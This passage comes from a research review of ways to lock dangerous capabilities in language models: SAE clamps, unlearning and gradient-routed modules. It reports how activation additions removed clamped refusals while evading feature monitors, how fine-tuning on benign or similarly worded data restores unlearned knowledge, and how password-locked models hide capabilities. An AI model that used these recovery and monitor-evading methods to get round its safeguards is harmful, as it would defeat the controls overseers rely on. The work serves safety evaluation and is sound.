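In the refusal setting, the clamp strengthens refusal features in Gemma-2B, so it suppresses answering. Recovery here means that the reply no longer opened with a refusal or a safety warning, which happened in 23 of 24 cases (95.8%). Only 15 of the 24 replies resembled the model's original answer, and 12 did so by a stricter standard. On a second collection of harmful requests, all 43 refusals disappeared, but only 19 replies resembled the original. The researchers note that a reply without a refusal can still be garbled or irrelevant, and they had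 not yet finished checking the replies by hand. The lower figures are more informative for a lock on a dangerous capability, because an attacker needs a usable answer.

### Why the reconstruction residual matters

Because a clamp leaves the reconstruction residual unchanged, part of every activation stays outside its control. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models settle on a language, researchers measure how much of an activation $h$ an SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ captures:

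$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat h - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

They treat this figure as a limit on what studying SAE features can establish. For example, if the activation is (3.6, 4.3) and the reconstruction is (3.5, 4.0), the figure is about 94%. The missing 6% may matter a great deal, because a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the output.

Cui and colleagues looked for this effect in the refusal setting. They split each successful addition into changes in the clamped features, changes in all other SAE features, and a remainder that the SAE's features could not express. They then applied each part separately with the clamp still on. The remainder removed the refusal in 23 of 24 cases, the changes in the other features in two, and the changes in the clamped features in none. A monitor that tracked only SAE features would therefore have missed most of what brought the answers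 back.

Clamping more refusal features did not stop the search from removing refusals. With 20 features clamped, it removed 42 of 45 refusals. With 61 clamped, it removed all 64, but only eight of the replies resembled the original answers. The wider clamp probably made recovery harder by damaging the model's general ability to answer.

Cui and colleagues' experiment shows that an addition outside the SAE's features can overcome the clamp. It doesn't show that the suppressed knowledge was already in the model's own residual, because the part they replayed came from the addition that their search produced. They also ran this analysis only on refusals, so it provides little evidence about where the WMDP-Bio answers came from.

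### Retained knowledge or a forced answer

The search for WMDP-Bio answers also targeted the correct option. If a tailored push can make the model choose B on a question whose answer it knows, a similar push might make it choose B on a question whose answer it never knew, or choose C when C is wrong. The 90 restored answers would then show how easily someone can steer the model, but would be weak evidence of what it has retained.

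Cui and colleagues ran several checks, but none settles the question. On six of the WMDP-Bio flips, they varied the limit on the size of the addition. A limit of 2 restored none of the answers, 5 restored four, and 10 restored all six. The clamped features did not change in any of these runs. So the answers didn't come back by chance, and restoring them didn't require an unlimited addition. In the second refusal test, the additions averaged about 5% of the size of the activations. But Cui and colleagues don't report trying to produce a wrong option or testing questions that the unclamped model couldn't answer. Those two controls would show whether correct answers were any easier to produce than wrong ones.

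The replies to harmful requests are somewhat better evidence that the model retains the capability, because a long answer with the original's structure is harder to force than a single letter. But even for these replies, the search targeted the model's original reply.

The experiments support the narrower claim that a clamp can suppress a behaviour without being a bottleneck for it. Cui and colleagues say they found recovery paths in the settings they tested but have not shown that every SAE intervention has one. Switching the clamp off is also a much simpler way to confirm that the knowledge is still there. An unlearned model has no clamp to switch off, so the design of the experiment matters more.

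### Capabilities that researchers hid on purpose

Researchers can be sure that a model has a hidden capability if they hid it themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password, and compared the resulting performance with the locked models' performance when given the password.

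On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training repeatedly on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the ability must have been there already. MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one recognisable group of problems also unlocked others, including some locked with a different password. The models had apparently learned a general tendency to perform badly, which a little training could remove.

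Training on poor examples recovered less of the capability. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama 7B but worse than they were with the password. When the researchers had only weak examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good attempts) still recovered most of the performance, provided the examples were not too weak. A capability that exceeds what anyone can demonstrate or judge would be harder to bring out. This limits auditors, but developers should not rely on it, because an attacker may have a few excellent examples.

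### Independent facts as a test of unlearning

Unlearning is harder to assess than a password lock because fine-tuning on the forbidden material might teach it to the model again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that can't be inferred from them. For example, knowing when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help date an unrelated event.

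They define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. If the WHO dated from 1949 instead of 1948, a model that had truly lost the date should end up with weights that are not predictably different. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No one can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by trying to recover the facts. Success shows that the information was still in the weights, but failure doesn't prove that it was gone.

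They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, including RMU, and kept only the unlearned models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. The facts to be unlearned came from dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For each test, they retrained the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a model that had only stopped giving the facts in one format wouldn't count as having forgotten them.

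The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training, it was at least 88% with every unlearning method. This rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 62%. Its advantage over chance would still be 81% of the original's.

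The retraining used four-fifths of the forgotten facts. That much data suits a test of whether information remains, but the result is less informative about how easily an attacker could recover it. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the model on random birthdays and then unlearned them. They concluded that tests on facts added this late may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training. Many later studies use this kind of material, usually facts about fictional writers from a benchmark called TOFU. If those facts come back easily, virology learned in the original training may come back more easily still.

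### How unlearning can hide a fact without erasing it

*Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests how an unlearned answer can return. It estimates each neuron's contribution to an answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation. A neuron with a positive contribution supports the answer, and one with a negative contribution opposes it. If a neuron contributes +0.3 to a forbidden answer, unlearning could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could leave it alone and make another neuron contribute −0.4. The answer disappears either way, but in the second case it returns if further training disrupts the opposing neuron.

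In Llama 3.2 3B, the opposing contributions generally grew much more than the supporting ones shrank. Yang and colleagues developed SSIUU, a method that penalises the growth of opposing contributions during unlearning. They used FaithUn, a set of three-option questions about celebrities, to compare it with other methods. They counted only questions that the unlearned models got wrong, so accuracy started at zero. They retrained each model on 10% or 30% of these questions, or on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and recorded the highest accuracy reached on the remaining questions.

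| Unlearning method | Llama: 10% of questions | Llama: 30% | Llama: Alpaca | Qwen: 10% of questions | Qwen: 30% | Qwen: Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 18.2% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% | 13.0% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forbidden answers less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has a similar aim but treats those answers as rejected responses in preference training. Both models tested have three billion parameters. The original Llama answered 91.9% of the full forget set correctly. After gradient ascent or RMU, retraining on a small share of the questions restored much of the lost accuracy.

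The evidence for recovery from harmless data is much weaker than Yang and colleagues suggest. Random guessing among three options would raise accuracy from zero to about 33%. None of the Alpaca results for Llama exceeds that, and among the methods in the table, only gradient ascent on Qwen clearly does. The low scores for SSIUU don't prove that it erased the facts, because a model that was still suppressing them could also keep giving the same wrong answers after light retraining.

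The results on TOFU are clearer because its answers are written out. With Llama, RMU cut the overlap with the correct answers from 90.4% to 14.0%, below the 19.7% that randomly mismatched answers would score. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, which would be about four question-and-answer pairs, overlap on the rest of the set returned to 88.0%. With SSIUU, the same retraining brought it to 31.8%. Retraining on Alpaca data again had little effect, leaving every method's overlap between 20% and 27%.

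### Recovery from data about something else

Whether harmless training data restores forgotten knowledge may depend on the data's sentence structure. Earlier work using the BLUR benchmark had found that data closer to the forgotten topic restored more knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the datasets in that earlier work differed in size, so some models had received more training than others. When they trained on each dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of closer data disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

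They then compared retraining on the same topic with retraining on the same form of question. Llama-2-7B had learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them, and the test was to give the full names of those ten. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember. The second set was closer in wording to the test questions, with an average similarity of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the first.

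With all three unlearning methods that Yoon and colleagues tried, retraining on similarly worded questions about other people's names brought back more than retraining on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing even after long retraining, while the questions about other people restored names after a few updates. This is strong evidence that the names were still in the weights, because a model can't learn the name of an author from Taipei and work out from it that an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date is called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

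It may also explain why Alpaca had so little effect, since its varied instructions don't look much like the forgotten questions. A customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless questions in a format similar to the forgotten ones could undo the unlearning by accident, and a provider that screened the training data by topic would have no reason to reject it. Yoon and colleagues found that rephrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning made this kind of recovery much less likely.

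People can read a fact directly from the weights of a very small network, but large models are too complicated for this. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, each true only when certain inputs are all on. They made the networks forget one clause, then retrained them on only the other clauses for up to 60 passes over the data. They counted the forgotten clause as recovered if the network detected at least 80% of the cases where it was true.

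When retrained after gradient ascent, 46% of the networks recovered the forgotten clause, in a median of 37 passes. Another unlearning method subtracts the weight change that training on the clause would produce. After that method, 83% of the networks recovered the clause, in a median of 14 passes. Both methods had barely altered the pattern of weights that encoded the clause, and retraining mostly reversed the changes they had made.

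The third method trained a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the forgotten clause. None of these networks recovered the clause from examples of the other clauses. They could still learn it from examples of the clause alone, in a median of 17 passes, compared with seven after gradient ascent. Because these networks never contained the knowledge, they serve as a control that most studies of language models lack. Their failure to recover the clause suggests that the recovery in the other two groups came from something left in the weights. Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for a model millions of times larger.

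### Knowledge left in the hidden states

Some studies look for forgotten knowledge in the model's hidden states (its activations) instead of retraining the model. Li and colleagues' linear probe found almost none in the unlearned WMDP models. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that such probes are too weak. They trained a more powerful kind that writes out an answer from a given layer's hidden states.

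They first prove that a model can hide information completely without losing it. The last step of a language model turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible token. If moving the hidden state in some direction adds 3 to every score, the probabilities stay the same, because only the differences between scores count. Any information along that direction never reaches the output. More generally, let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $R$ the hidden state, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. Under some simplifying assumptions about noise,

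$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the average position along the direction for each value of the fact, and $N(\mu_S)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$ both measure how widely those positions are spread. $\tau^2$ is the amount of noise, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the direction affects the differences between token scores. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, so does the information about the fact in the output, while the information in the hidden state stays the same. The proof shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that unlearning causes it.

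To check whether unlearned models still held the forgotten answers, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a probe for each layer on 80% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. They used TOFU, the news articles in MUSE-News, and a version of WMDP-Bio without answer options. On all three, the probes generally recovered more than the models' outputs revealed. When asked a MUSE-News question about the year the entertainer Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 of 32 gave the correct year, 2005. On WMDP-Bio, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods they compared, at 31.2%, but was more vulnerable to the new probes than NPO.

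The probes' training is also the weak point of the experiment. A probe trained on most of the forgotten questions and answers may pick up facts that help it answer the rest, especially when several questions concern the same author or article. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report how well such probes do on a model that never saw the material, so it isn't clear how much of the recovered information came from the unlearned model.

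Their retraining results have a similar problem. On MUSE-News, the original model scored 56.3 for reproducing the articles word for word, and NPO lowered this to 0.3. After 75 training steps on a small part of the forget set, the score was 41.5. But with two other methods, it rose to 73.2 and 78.9. Knowledge that survived unlearning can't explain scores above the original 56.3, so the retraining must have taught the model some of the text again.

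Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed an unlearning method that trains the model against its own probes. It kept the score after retraining to 26.8, though training took two to three times as long as with NPO alone. Even so, when they measured leakage across 64 sampled answers to each question, this model scored 80.6, compared with 96.4 for the original. Sampling many answers requires no access to the weights. But some of the news answers are as short as a year, so 64 attempts will sometimes include the right one by luck.

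### What this means for each kind of lock

Someone who holds the original weights can defeat a clamp or a refusal adapter by leaving it off, without using any of these recovery methods. If the developer has merged the adapter into the weights, the results with password-locked models suggest that a few good examples could be enough to undo an edit that only teaches a model to withhold a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues also cite several studies in which very little fine-tuning removed a model's safety training.

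Unlearning is slightly harder for someone with the weights to undo, because they have to retrain the model. In most of these experiments, retraining took between a handful and a few hundred examples, on models of up to eight billion parameters. The newer methods that directly target hidden knowledge held up better, but their developers tested them against retraining mainly on knowledge of celebrities, invented authors and news articles. These tests don't show how well the methods would work on a broad technical field.

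Users who can only send text are much less able to get around a clamp, because they can't add a chosen vector to the activations. Cui and colleagues caution against treating their method as a practical jailbreak. When they instead optimised an artificial addition to the prompt, it also removed refusals but moved the clamped refusal features much further, so a monitor would have been more likely to notice. This supports Farrell and colleagues' suggestion of using a clamp behind an API, even though the clamp is not a bottleneck.

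Fine-tuning through a service is the most awkward case. The provider can keep a clamp attached, which slowed the capability's recovery in the tests of Dynamic SAE Guardrails. If the provider relies on unlearning alone, harmless customer data could unintentionally restore the capability, so the provider would have to retest the model after every round of fine-tuning.

Deleting a removable module could avoid the problem, but only if training has kept the restricted knowledge out of the parts that remain.

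## Can training put a capability in a part that can be switched off?

Training can put most of a capability in a removable module, at least in models of up to five billion parameters. The evidence is mainly how well these models predict text on the restricted subject, and the models were not given the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

Ordinary training doesn't let a developer control where a model stores knowledge. After each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error, and adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. Knowledge from virology papers therefore mixes with everything else the model learns, and unlearning methods have to separate the two afterwards. A developer can instead choose where the knowledge will go before training starts.

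### Gradient routing and absorption

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method behind most of this work. They label some of the training data and use the labels to decide which parts of the network can learn from it. If $a$ is the output of a layer, they replace it during training with

$$\tilde a = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \mathrm{sg}(a)$$

Here $m$ is a mask with one number per neuron, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The stop-gradient function, sg, returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient from passing back through it. So $\tilde a$ always equals $a$, and the mask changes what the model learns from a text without changing its predictions on that text. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the developer reserves the fourth for virology. On a virology paper, the mask (0, 0, 0, 1) lets the gradient pass back only through that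 neuron. After training, the developer deletes it.

A developer who could label every virology text could simply leave those texts out of the training data. The case for gradient routing therefore depends on what happens to the texts nobody labelled. Cloud and colleagues found that what the model learns from them also tends to end up in the reserved region, an effect they call absorption. In one experiment, they trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

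Their explanation for absorption is that routing the labelled texts creates useful features in the reserved region, which also runs on related texts without labels. The features already improve predictions on those texts. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so training does less to build the same features there. The explanation requires the reserved region to run alongside the rest of the network. Consistent with this, DEMix, an earlier design that gives each subject its own module and runs only one module at a time, showed no absorption.

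To compare routing with data filtering, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict the fifth of the stories that contained words such as "forest" or "tree". When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of that ability than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained the model on 64 of the stories. When every story had a label, filtering made the ability hardest to restore by retraining, and routing did no better than RMU once they allowed for general damage to the model. That damage grew with the amount of text they routed.

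They also tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion parameters by routing only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons hurt the model's performance slightly more on ordinary web text than on the biology papers in WMDP's forget set, so the model needed brief training on web text to repair the damage. The researchers then retrained it on two of the biology papers. Its loss on other papers from the set remained 0.18 above the original, compared with 0.03 on web text. If the loss is in nats, the model gave the correct next token in those other papers about 17% less probability than before, on geometric average. Routing so few words had a real effect, but it was small enough that the model can probably still do most of what it could do before.

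### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, made the routing stricter and less disruptive. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. On text labelled as forbidden, the whole model runs and computes gradients as usual, but SGTM zeroes the gradients of all unreserved weights before the update. On text labelled as harmless, it switches off the reserved weights, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. On all other text, the whole model runs and learns normally.

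The original method blocks the error signal partway through the network, which also disturbs what earlier layers learn. It still lets forbidden text change some unreserved weights, including those that carry a neuron's output back to the residual stream. SGTM avoids both problems by masking the weight updates instead.

To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the capability to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. By this measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition, because all the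 text a filter misses stays in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but these are all tiny models, and Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English.

Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. With the masks off, Spanish text produced larger updates, relative to the size of the weights, in the reserved part than in the rest of the network. But the rest received updates of similar size from both languages, so they point out that update size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

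A more realistic experiment removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on the English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier had labelled each article by subject, so biology also appeared in articles with other labels. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

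They converted each model's loss into the amount of compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach it. On biology, SGTM lost the equivalent of 99% of the original training compute, compared with 95% and 96% for the two filters. On the neighbouring sciences, SGTM lost 38%, the weak filter 7% and the strict filter 67%. SGTM therefore removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept considerably more of the neighbouring sciences. It also lost about 5% on general knowledge, while the filters gained 10% and 15% because they used the same amount of compute to train on more general text.

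Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. The RMU model needed only 50 steps, or about 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models both took 350, or about 92 million biology tokens. Some of SGTM's resistance may reflect a slightly worse model. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early to match SGTM's general performance, SGTM's recovery eventually followed the same course as the weakly filtered model's.

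A lock also requires the model to be good at the restricted subject when the reserved part is on. With the strict form of SGTM, biology performance already corresponded to an 85% loss of compute before deletion, so an approved biologist would have gained little from the unlocked version. Looser masks improved biology performance considerably and still allowed strong removal afterwards.

### GRAM's core and auxiliary modules

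Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to serve users with different permissions from one model. In each layer they keep a large MLP, called the core, and add one small MLP for each restricted capability. The core and the modules receive the same input, and the layer adds up the outputs of those that are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

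$E_1$ is the core and the other $E_i$ are the modules. $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ runs and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_1$ is always 1. Suppose that on some token the core returns (2, 1) and the virology module returns (0.5, −1). The layer then returns (2.5, 0) for a user with permission for virology and (2, 1) for everyone else.

GRAM resembles a mixture-of-experts model, which also divides its layers into modules. But a mixture-of-experts model learns which modules to use for each token. In GRAM, the labels determine which modules are used during training, and the operator chooses which to use afterwards.

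| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, and sometimes one random module | Everything that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core and other shared weights only sometimes |
| Unlabelled (one experiment only) | The core and all modules | Everything |

Each "sometimes" stands for a probability that the developer sets. In the main experiment, a random module was active for 20% of the general batches, and the shared weights learned from 50% of the batches on restricted subjects.

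### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report nearly all their results as a compute ratio, which measures how far through its training an ordinary model would have been when it reached the same loss. Raw losses are hard to compare across subjects because a given difference in loss can take very little compute to close early in training and a great deal later on.

They first train a baseline, an ordinary model given all the data, and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. To these points they fit a curve that gives the loss after $s$ training steps:

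$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Reading the curve backwards, $L^{-1}(\ell)$ is the number of steps the baseline needs to reach a loss of $\ell$. The compute ratio is then

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

Suppose $A = 20$, $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ for virology, and the baseline trains for 100,000 steps. Its final loss is 20 / 10 = 2.0. With the virology module off, the GRAM model has a loss of 2.2. The baseline reached that loss after $(20/2.2)^5$, or about 62,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.62.

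In this example, a loss only 10% higher than the baseline's corresponds to 38% less training, or a ratio of 0.62. The ratio compares amounts of training, so it doesn't measure how much virology the model has kept or what share of questions it would answer. A ratio of zero isn't a realistic target, because anyone who reads English well can predict many of the words in a virology paper. The useful comparison is with a model trained without the restricted texts.

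The two probabilities also affect the ratio. In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues found that when modules never ran on general text, the core scored 0.98 on its own but only 0.87 with a module switched on. When a module always ran, the core came to depend on it and scored 0.79 alone. A moderate setting brought both scores to about 0.93.

Letting the core learn from restricted text involves a more serious trade-off. When the core never learned from it, the ratio on restricted subjects was 0.88 with their modules on and 0.69 with them off. When it always did, the figures rose to 1.04 and 0.89. The developer therefore chooses between a better product for approved users and a tighter lock for everyone else. In the main experiment, the core trained on half of the restricted batches, so a model whose virology module has been deleted has still had some training in virology. The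 case for treating it as if it had none depends on testing how much of the capability comes back.

### Four restricted subjects and five permission profiles

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and restricted four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The core data was about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, other code and general scientific papers. Each restricted subject had only 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Roland and colleagues processed the general papers in the same way as the restricted ones, so that a difference in score would reflect the subject rather than the formatting.

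The researchers tested five permission profiles, one with only the core and four with the core and a single module. To produce the same profiles by data filtering, they trained five separate models, which took five times as much computing. They also compared GRAM with two other approaches. One was to train a model on core data alone, freeze it, and teach it each restricted subject through a separate LoRA adapter. The other was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of forbidden text.

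At 800 million parameters, GRAM and the LoRA branches both nearly matched filtering on general text and on restricted subjects, whether those subjects were switched on or off. To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. This fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's unlearning. GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did.

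An earlier experiment with a 26-million-parameter model shows the same pattern in more detail. Its restricted subjects were four topics in a collection of children's stories. "Full branches" are complete copies of the core model that the researchers fine-tuned on one topic each.

| Method | General stories | Topics switched on | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
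| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full branches | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Removing a topic left the writing fluent. One test story began with a boy waking to a strange whirring sound outside his home. GRAM continued it with a glowing object and a small alien when the module for alien encounters was on, but had the boy see tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off. A filtered model also produced a robot.

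The LoRA branches deserve more attention than a baseline usually gets. They matched GRAM in the main experiment and use a standard technique. The frozen core has never been trained on the restricted texts, which gives a clearer assurance than GRAM can if the labels are accurate. The branches also avoid Locket's problem of failing open.

Roland and colleagues caution that the experiment suited LoRA because each adapter trained only briefly on a small amount of text. An adapter may be too small to hold a subject with far more material. The shape of the added part seems to matter less than how it is trained, since the results hardly changed when the team built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters in a 100-million-parameter model.

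### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's clearest advantage appeared when labels were incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general, so they trained the core on unlabelled virology papers. For GRAM, they ran and updated the core and every module on unlabelled text.

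With all restricted subjects switched off, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The researchers attribute the result to absorption, in which the modules take in most of the knowledge from the unlabelled papers, but they have not tested this directly.

This result is important because no one can label trillions of tokens accurately, but its scope is narrow. The researchers had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual relative size for the method to work well, and they tested only the profile with every module off. The score of 0.60 therefore shows that switching the modules off restricts the capability, but not how much of it an approved user gets with them on. The comparison also leaves out an obvious improvement to filtering, in which a developer with labels for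 half of the data trains a classifier on them and uses it to label the rest. That classifier would still miss some texts, probably the ones that look least like ordinary virology. The Wikipedia experiment with SGTM is better evidence on this kind of error, because its labels came from a real classifier.

### Several permissions at once

A hospital laboratory might need both virology and nuclear physics, so the modules also have to work together. Roland and colleagues compared virology scores with only the virology module on and with all four modules on. GRAM's score hardly changed, even though the four had never run together in training. The LoRA branches got worse on every subject when the researchers added the four adapters together. The researchers don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. Training the core with random modules attached may have helped, since it made the core less sensitive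 to them.

Adding more modules also did little harm. On the children's stories, the researchers increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of restricted text the same. Scores stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and around 0.9 on topics that were switched on. The ratio for removed topics ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74, and from 0.71 to 0.84 after retraining, rising modestly as topics were added. By comparison, Locket's refusal adapters began to leak at six.

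An operator can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. In the 800-million-parameter model, performance on the restricted subject rose steadily with this number while performance on general text stayed flat. A provider could in principle offer a user a model with its virology module partly on, though it is hard to say which questions that model would get right.

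### From 50 million to five billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the virology profile at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. General and virology performance stayed high, while the compute ratio on the three removed subjects fell as the models grew. GRAM and the LoRA branches stayed close to a filtered model at every size.

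The researchers suggest that a small model gets better at predicting nuclear physics papers mostly by getting better at English, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already mastered English, so more of its improvement comes from learning nuclear physics itself, and leaving out that subject hurts its predictions more. If this is right, separation should become easier to see in larger models, which is encouraging for using GRAM in frontier systems.

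Removed subjects were also harder to recover in larger models, partly because of how the test was designed. The retraining sample stayed at about half a million tokens while the training data grew a hundredfold. The sample was equivalent to more than a fifth of the text on a restricted subject for the smallest model, but about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a fixed collection of papers would face the same growing disadvantage, but one who could download the literature would not.

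The evidence is also weakest for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model per method at 2 and 5 billion parameters, compared with three at smaller sizes. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to their own settings. At smaller sizes, they had trained GRAM on extra restricted text to compensate for a training procedure that weakened the modules. They replaced the procedure for the largest model but kept the extra text. The explanation is plausible, since replacing the procedure in a 200-million-parameter model raised the virology score from 0.75 to 1.11, but they did not rerun the largest model to confirm it.

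### What a working lock would still need

All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. A model that predicts virology papers badly on average might still know the few facts an attacker needs. Roland and colleagues did not test whether their models could answer questions or carry out tasks, and Shilov and colleagues considered theirs too small for WMDP to be informative.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery test represents an attacker with limited material. They expect that more data or computing would partly restore the capability, even in a filtered model. The test therefore doesn't show that the capability can't come back, but the filtered model is still a fair standard, since a lock can hardly be expected to leave a model less able to learn than one that never had the knowledge.

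The GRAM experiments did not include training models to follow instructions or refuse requests. Such training could strengthen or weaken the separation. If the instruction data contained answers about viruses and training on it updated the whole network, the core might learn some of the restricted subject. The provider could route that data too, but would have to label it first.

A developer also has to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a model. If a new danger is discovered afterwards, the model will have no module for it, whereas a provider can add a clamp or an adapter at any time. As with other locks, no choice of module will cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a permitted one that relies on the same knowledge.

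### Smaller units than a subject

GRAM needs a module for every restricted subject, which would be impractical for thousands of separate restrictions. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles so that they could switch off any single article.

Each layer's MLP neurons are divided into 500 shared ones, which run on every text, and a pool of 8,000 "sinks". Each article uses 100 sinks, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. Two articles share about one sink per layer on average, and there are so many possible selections that the model doesn't need more neurons for more articles.

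Unlike gradient routing, this method lets every neuron that runs learn from the text. Interference between articles produces the separation. If a fact appears in only one article, training on other articles keeps disturbing what the shared neurons have learned about it, but rarely disturbs that article's sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first. Once they predict it well, little error remains for the shared neurons to learn from. A fact that appears in many articles is reinforced often enough for the shared neurons to retain it.

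When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles also mentioned. Its scores closely matched those of a model trained without the article. The unlearning methods gradient ascent and NPO damaged the model's knowledge of related facts about as fast as they removed the intended ones.

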